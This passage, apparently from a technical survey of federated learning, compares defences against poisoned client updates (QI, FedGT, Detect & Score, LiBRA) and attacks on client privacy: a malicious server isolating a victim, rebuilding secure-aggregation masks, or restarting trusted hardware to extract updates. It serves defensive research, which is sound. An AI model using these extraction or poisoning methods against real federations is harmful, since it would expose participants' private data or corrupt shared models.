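The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum of −18. It can detect a problem in this round but can't trace it to C. The real protocol draws masks from a large range of whole numbers that wraps around at the end, so a single message reveals nothing about the update.

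If C drops out before sending its message, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. To handle this, each client splits its secret key into shares in advance and gives one to every other client. If at least t of those clients combine their shares of C's key, they can rebuild C's masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this rebuilding as a major bottleneck in large federations.

With this recovery method, the server could also uncover A's update by falsely claiming that A has dropped out, rebuilding A's masks and subtracting them from the message A did send. SecAgg prevents this by having every client add a second, private mask, which it also splits into shares. For each client, the others help rebuild either the pairwise masks or the private mask, but never both.

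Some defences can work within these limits. A server can compute the geometric median through a series of secure averages, but this doesn't identify any attackers. Clients can still report their own loss or accuracy, but the server can't check these reports. To score clients itself, the server needs some other information about them.

### QI: scoring clients by the rounds they took part in

The sum of a few updates still says something about the clients in it. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, used this to score clients with a method called QI. After each round, the server tests the new global model on its own data and notes how much the accuracy improved. It then adjusts the scores of the clients that took part:

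- If a round improved the model more than the round before, its clients gain a point and the clients of the earlier round lose one.
- If a round made the model worse, its clients lose a point.

Suppose accuracy rises 4 points in round 1, when A and B train, falls 1 point in round 2, when B and D train, and rises 3 points in round 3, when A and C train. B and D each lose one point from their scores because accuracy fell in round 2 and another because round 3 had a better result, so both are at −2. A and C are at +1. If D is the attacker, B has received the same penalty, and the server can't tell them apart until they train in different rounds.

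Separating bad clients from honest ones by score takes many rounds in a large federation. After 100 rounds with five clients, two per round, a client that reversed its gradients scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average. With 100 clients, ten per round, the gap was only 1 to 6 points, because each client trained in about ten rounds and its update was one of ten in each sum. A free-rider that sent zeros scored higher than the average honest client in two of the four tests with 100 clients.

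Pejó and colleagues describe QI as a privacy leak as well as a tool. Its scores ranked clients by data quality, which secure aggregation might be expected to hide. Having every client train in every round would prevent both the leak and the scoring.

### FedGT: overlapping groups in one round

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) assigns clients to overlapping groups within a single round and runs secure aggregation separately in each, instead of relying on random selection to produce useful groups. The idea comes from group testing, which finds infected people with fewer tests by pooling samples.

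Suppose the server puts clients A, B and C in one group, and C and D in another. Each client has a 10% chance of being malicious, and the server's test is always right about whether a group contains an attacker. The table gives the probability that each client is malicious after the tests.

| Group A, B, C | Group C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
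| Poisoned | Clean | 53% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 16% | 16% | 85% | 23% |

When both groups are poisoned, C is the main suspect because one attacker would explain both results. When only the first group is poisoned, the server can't distinguish A from B, and dropping both will usually lose an honest client. FedGT does the same calculation with more groups and allows for mistaken tests. It designs the groups using error-correcting codes, which were developed to locate errors in transmitted data.

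The actual test uses a small validation set. The server clusters the groups' combined models by their performance and by the main direction in which they differ, and treats the best-performing cluster as clean, so at least one group always passes, even if every group contains an attacker. If C were the only attacker here, a server that passed the better group would probably accept A, B and C and wrongly flag D, because two honest updates would dilute C's.

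Smaller groups make attackers easier to find but give clients less privacy. The server can also add and subtract group sums, so privacy depends on the smallest set of clients whose sum it can work out. In this example, that set is C and D, so FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among two clients.

That guarantee counts only the group sums. If the server drops C and then collects the sum of the remaining clients' updates from the same round, it can compute

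(A + B + C) + (C + D) − (A + B + D) = 2C

and so learn exactly what C sent. A real system would have to include the final sum when it designs its groups.

### Detect & Score: combining the two

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines FedGT and QI for federations in which every client trains in every round. It keeps FedGT's groups but scores them with QI's rules, comparing each group with the others in the same round and with those in the rounds before and after. It also extends FedGT to several rounds by adding up the evidence from each.

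The tests used 15 clients for 20 rounds, with attackers that shifted every label by one class. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the server flags, and 1 is a perfect score. The cosine method compares each client's model with the global update, so it offers no privacy unless the comparison is encrypted.

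| Data | Attackers | QI with groups, many rounds | FedGT, many rounds | FedGT, one round | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Skin lesions | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

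With non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the grouped version of QI was better at finding attackers than a method that reads every client's model, but the results varied widely between runs. For a single attacker, the standard deviation was 0.36, half the average score. The grouped version also ranked clients by label noise better than leave-one-out did on both non-IID datasets, but worse on IID data.

Testing in every round weakens privacy late in training, when a client's model barely changes from one round to the next. If the server gets the sum of models A, B and C in one round and the sum of A and B in the next, the difference is approximately C. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose groups that protect clients within each round and left protection across rounds as an open problem. Like other performance scores, the scores from these tests would probably miss a backdoor.

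### LiBRA: a fingerprint instead of an update

LiBRA, by Tijani and colleagues, is the Krum variant mentioned earlier. It compares small summaries, called fingerprints, instead of full updates. A fingerprint describes how a client's model responds to artificial inputs. For a task with C classes, the client computes its fingerprint in four steps.

1. It generates ten inputs of random noise for each class. All clients start from the same noise.
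2. It adjusts each input 1,000 times so that its own model gives a higher logit for that class. A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before turning the scores into probabilities.
3. It feeds the finished inputs to its model and records the logits for all C classes.
4. It averages the ten results for each class, which gives a table of C × C numbers.

With ten classes, the fingerprint has 100 numbers regardless of model size. The largest model tested had 4.9 million parameters, about 49,000 times as many.

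Suppose there are two classes, and two honest clients have the fingerprints (9, −3; −2, 8) and (8, −3; −2, 9). Their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A client that mislabels some class 1 examples as class 2 might have (6, 1; −2, 8), because its model gives class 2 a higher logit on inputs made for class 1. Its squared distance from the first honest client is 9 + 16 = 25, so Krum would give it a worse score.

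### The margin that keeps attackers out

Tijani and colleagues prove that this selection excludes every attacker if the fingerprints are far enough apart. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest clients, and suppose every attacker is at least (1 + γ)Δ from every honest client. The server selects clients one at a time, and n′ is the number still being scored in the last step. With at most f attackers and n′ > 2f + 1, it selects only honest clients if

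(1 + γ)² > (n′ − f − 2) / (n′ − 2f − 1)

With ten clients and two attackers, Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. An honest client always has at least six honest neighbours, so it scores at most 6Δ². An attacker's one accomplice can be at distance zero, but its other five neighbours are honest, so it scores at least 5(1 + γ)²Δ². A margin of γ = 0.1 makes that 6.05Δ², just enough to exclude the attacker. The version of Multi-Krum that selects three clients needs a margin of about 0.16.

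The proof also applies to distances between full updates, and it doesn't show that real fingerprints have this margin. The margin shrinks as honest clients' models differ more, so it is least likely to hold for non-IID data.

### How fingerprints compare with full updates

The experiments used 100 clients with IID data, and each round had exactly two attackers among its ten clients. The table gives results for Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two networks. The first number is accuracy on ordinary images, and the second is how often the attack succeeded.

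| Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum on updates | Multi-Krum on fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, one-pixel mark | 82.0%, 98.4% | 77.4%, 10.4% | 81.1%, 10.3% |
| Flipping four classes | 60.1%, 64.9% | 76.7%, 9.9% | 81.6%, 5.9% |
| Flipping one class | 76.8%, 46.6% | 77.5%, 16.3% | 81.1%, 12.0% |

Neither Krum nor Multi-Krum selected an attacker in the last ten rounds of any run, whether they used distances between updates or between fingerprints. In a separate test under a backdoor attack, both kinds of distance ranked attackers almost equally well on the same updates. The probability of ranking a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest client differed by at most 0.006 between them.

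The method reduces the server's work but adds to the clients', because adjusting the inputs takes 78% to 217% as long as a round of local training. In earlier experiments, 100 adjustments worked about as well as 1,000 on the two smaller networks, which would cut the adjustment time by a factor of ten.

### What the fingerprint leaves exposed

The fingerprint alone doesn't hide a client's update, because clients still upload their full updates for the server to combine. In principle, the server could choose clients by their fingerprints and then run secure aggregation among them. This would work for Multi-Krum, which only needs an average, although the average would cover only three clients. Secure aggregation couldn't protect Krum's single chosen client, whose update becomes the new model.

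A fingerprint also isn't guaranteed to come from the same model as the update sent with it. An attacker could train one model honestly to produce the fingerprint and send a poisoned update from another. Under secure aggregation, the server couldn't compare the two afterwards.

An attacker who sends a truthful fingerprint can also change the model's 4.9 million parameters in millions of independent directions with almost no effect on the fingerprint, because the fingerprint has only 100 numbers. Tijani and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses but tested neither, so there is no evidence yet that LiBRA works against attackers who adapt to it.

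### A server that isolates its victim

Secure aggregation protects a client only if the other clients in the sum are genuine, and the server chooses those clients. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a server can abuse this choice, called biased selection attacks.

A server can work out one client's update by selecting that client and filling the other places with accomplices, which can be fake clients that the server created. If the updates sum to 7.3 and the two accomplices report sending 2.0 and 4.2, the targeted client must have sent 1.1.

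A server without accomplices needs two rounds to estimate a victim's model. In the first, it selects the victim and a group of other clients. In the second, it sends the same global model to that group without the victim. The other clients start from the same model and train on the same data, so they return nearly the same models both times. Subtracting the second sum of returned models from the first gives approximately the victim's model.

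Nguyen and colleagues tested the second method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, six per round. The server used the approximate model to guess whether particular images had been in the victim's training data. It was right 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing, and 92% of the time for one class.

Selection by score makes this attack easier to hide because a client can't tell whether the server chose it for its good score or to isolate it. A server could also isolate a client by accident if it keeps the same team for several rounds, as FedFiTS does, and then drops one low-scoring member.

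### Lotto: selection that clients can check

Nguyen and colleagues propose selecting clients with random numbers from a blockchain, so that clients can verify that the selection was random. Lotto (Jiang et al., USENIX Security 2024) needs no blockchain and also supports selection by score.

Each client determines for itself whether it takes part. It enters the round number and its secret key into a verifiable random function, which returns a random-looking number and a proof that the client computed it correctly. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the numbers run from 0 to 10 and a client takes part if its number is below 3. The selected clients then check one another's proofs, so the server can't add an accomplice whose number is too high. The server also can't predict who will take part, because it doesn't know the secret keys.

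The server could still ignore honest clients that volunteer. Clients therefore refuse to continue unless the list of participants has the agreed length and the population is at least a set size. Lotto invites about 30% more clients than it needs, in case the random draw selects too few, and the server removes the surplus. In the worst case, the server removes only honest clients, which raises the expected share of its accomplices by a factor of about 1.3.

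Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 clients collude with the server and each round has 200 participants. Without protection, the server could fill a whole round with them. With Lotto, the chance that they make up more than 5% of a round is at most about 1 in 8 million.

This matters for SecAgg because a server with enough accomplices can rebuild both of a client's masks, which the protocol forbids. Forty accomplices are enough when there are 100 participants and t = 70. The server tells 30 of the 60 honest clients that the victim has dropped out and tells the other 30 that it hasn't. Each group of 30, together with the accomplices, supplies the 70 shares needed to rebuild one of the masks.

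Honest clients can't verify scores in the same way, because a score depends on other clients' data or computing speed, which they can't see. Lotto therefore uses scores only to exclude the worst clients, then draws at random from the rest. If 5% of clients are accomplices and the server excludes 20% of all clients, choosing only honest ones, the accomplices' share of the remaining pool rises only to 6.25%. Excluding 75% would raise it to 20%. The method is suited to removing a few bad clients, but it can't concentrate training on a few very good ones.

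In tests with 700 clients, 70 of them taking part in each round, Jiang and colleagues excluded clients in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. Training reached its target accuracy 1.6 to 3.0 times as fast as with random selection, and about as fast as with Oort or slightly faster. The simulated devices included a small number of very slow ones, which favours this approach. Lotto lengthened rounds by at most 10%.

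### DIST-FL: scoring inside protected hardware

A server can also run its code in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change. The code there could read every update and compute any score, including Krum's, without revealing the updates to the operator. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the operator can still block messages and restart the program from an earlier saved state, so this protection isn't enough.

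Restarting lets the operator repeat a round with one client missing. If all 50 updates average G₁ and the 49 without client j's average G₂, then client j's update is 50·G₁ − 49·G₂. Krum reveals more, since its output is one client's update. The operator can block that client and run Krum again to get another client's update. Wu and colleagues give a factorial upper bound on the number of runs needed to extract all the updates, but the runs for each step add rather than multiply, so about 1,225 should be enough for 50 clients.

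The operator can skew the model in the same way. In one test, 30 of 100 clients held pictures of trucks, and the server excluded 25 of those clients before selecting 50 for training. The resulting model recognised trucks poorly. The operator doesn't need to know in advance which clients have truck pictures. It can rerun a round, leaving out different clients each time, and see how the model changes, which amounts to computing a contribution score and using it to decide whom to exclude.

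DIST-FL replaces the single server with 2f + 1 servers in protected hardware, of which up to f may be malicious. Before revealing the selected clients or the combined model, the leading server must record the result in a shared ledger that it can't rewrite, so a restart can't produce a different result. The leader must also compare the updates it received with those other servers received, and can't combine them until f + 1 servers have confirmed the list of updates. With three servers, one of them malicious, two must confirm the list, so at least one honest server has checked for missing clients.

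Wu and colleagues ran the system on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients, and it was about as fast as a single protected server. Its guarantees hold only if the hardware keeps protected data secret, and they do not cover side-channel attacks, which infer that data from signs such as timing. Wu and colleagues rely on whatever robust rule the operator runs inside the hardware to handle poisoning by clients.
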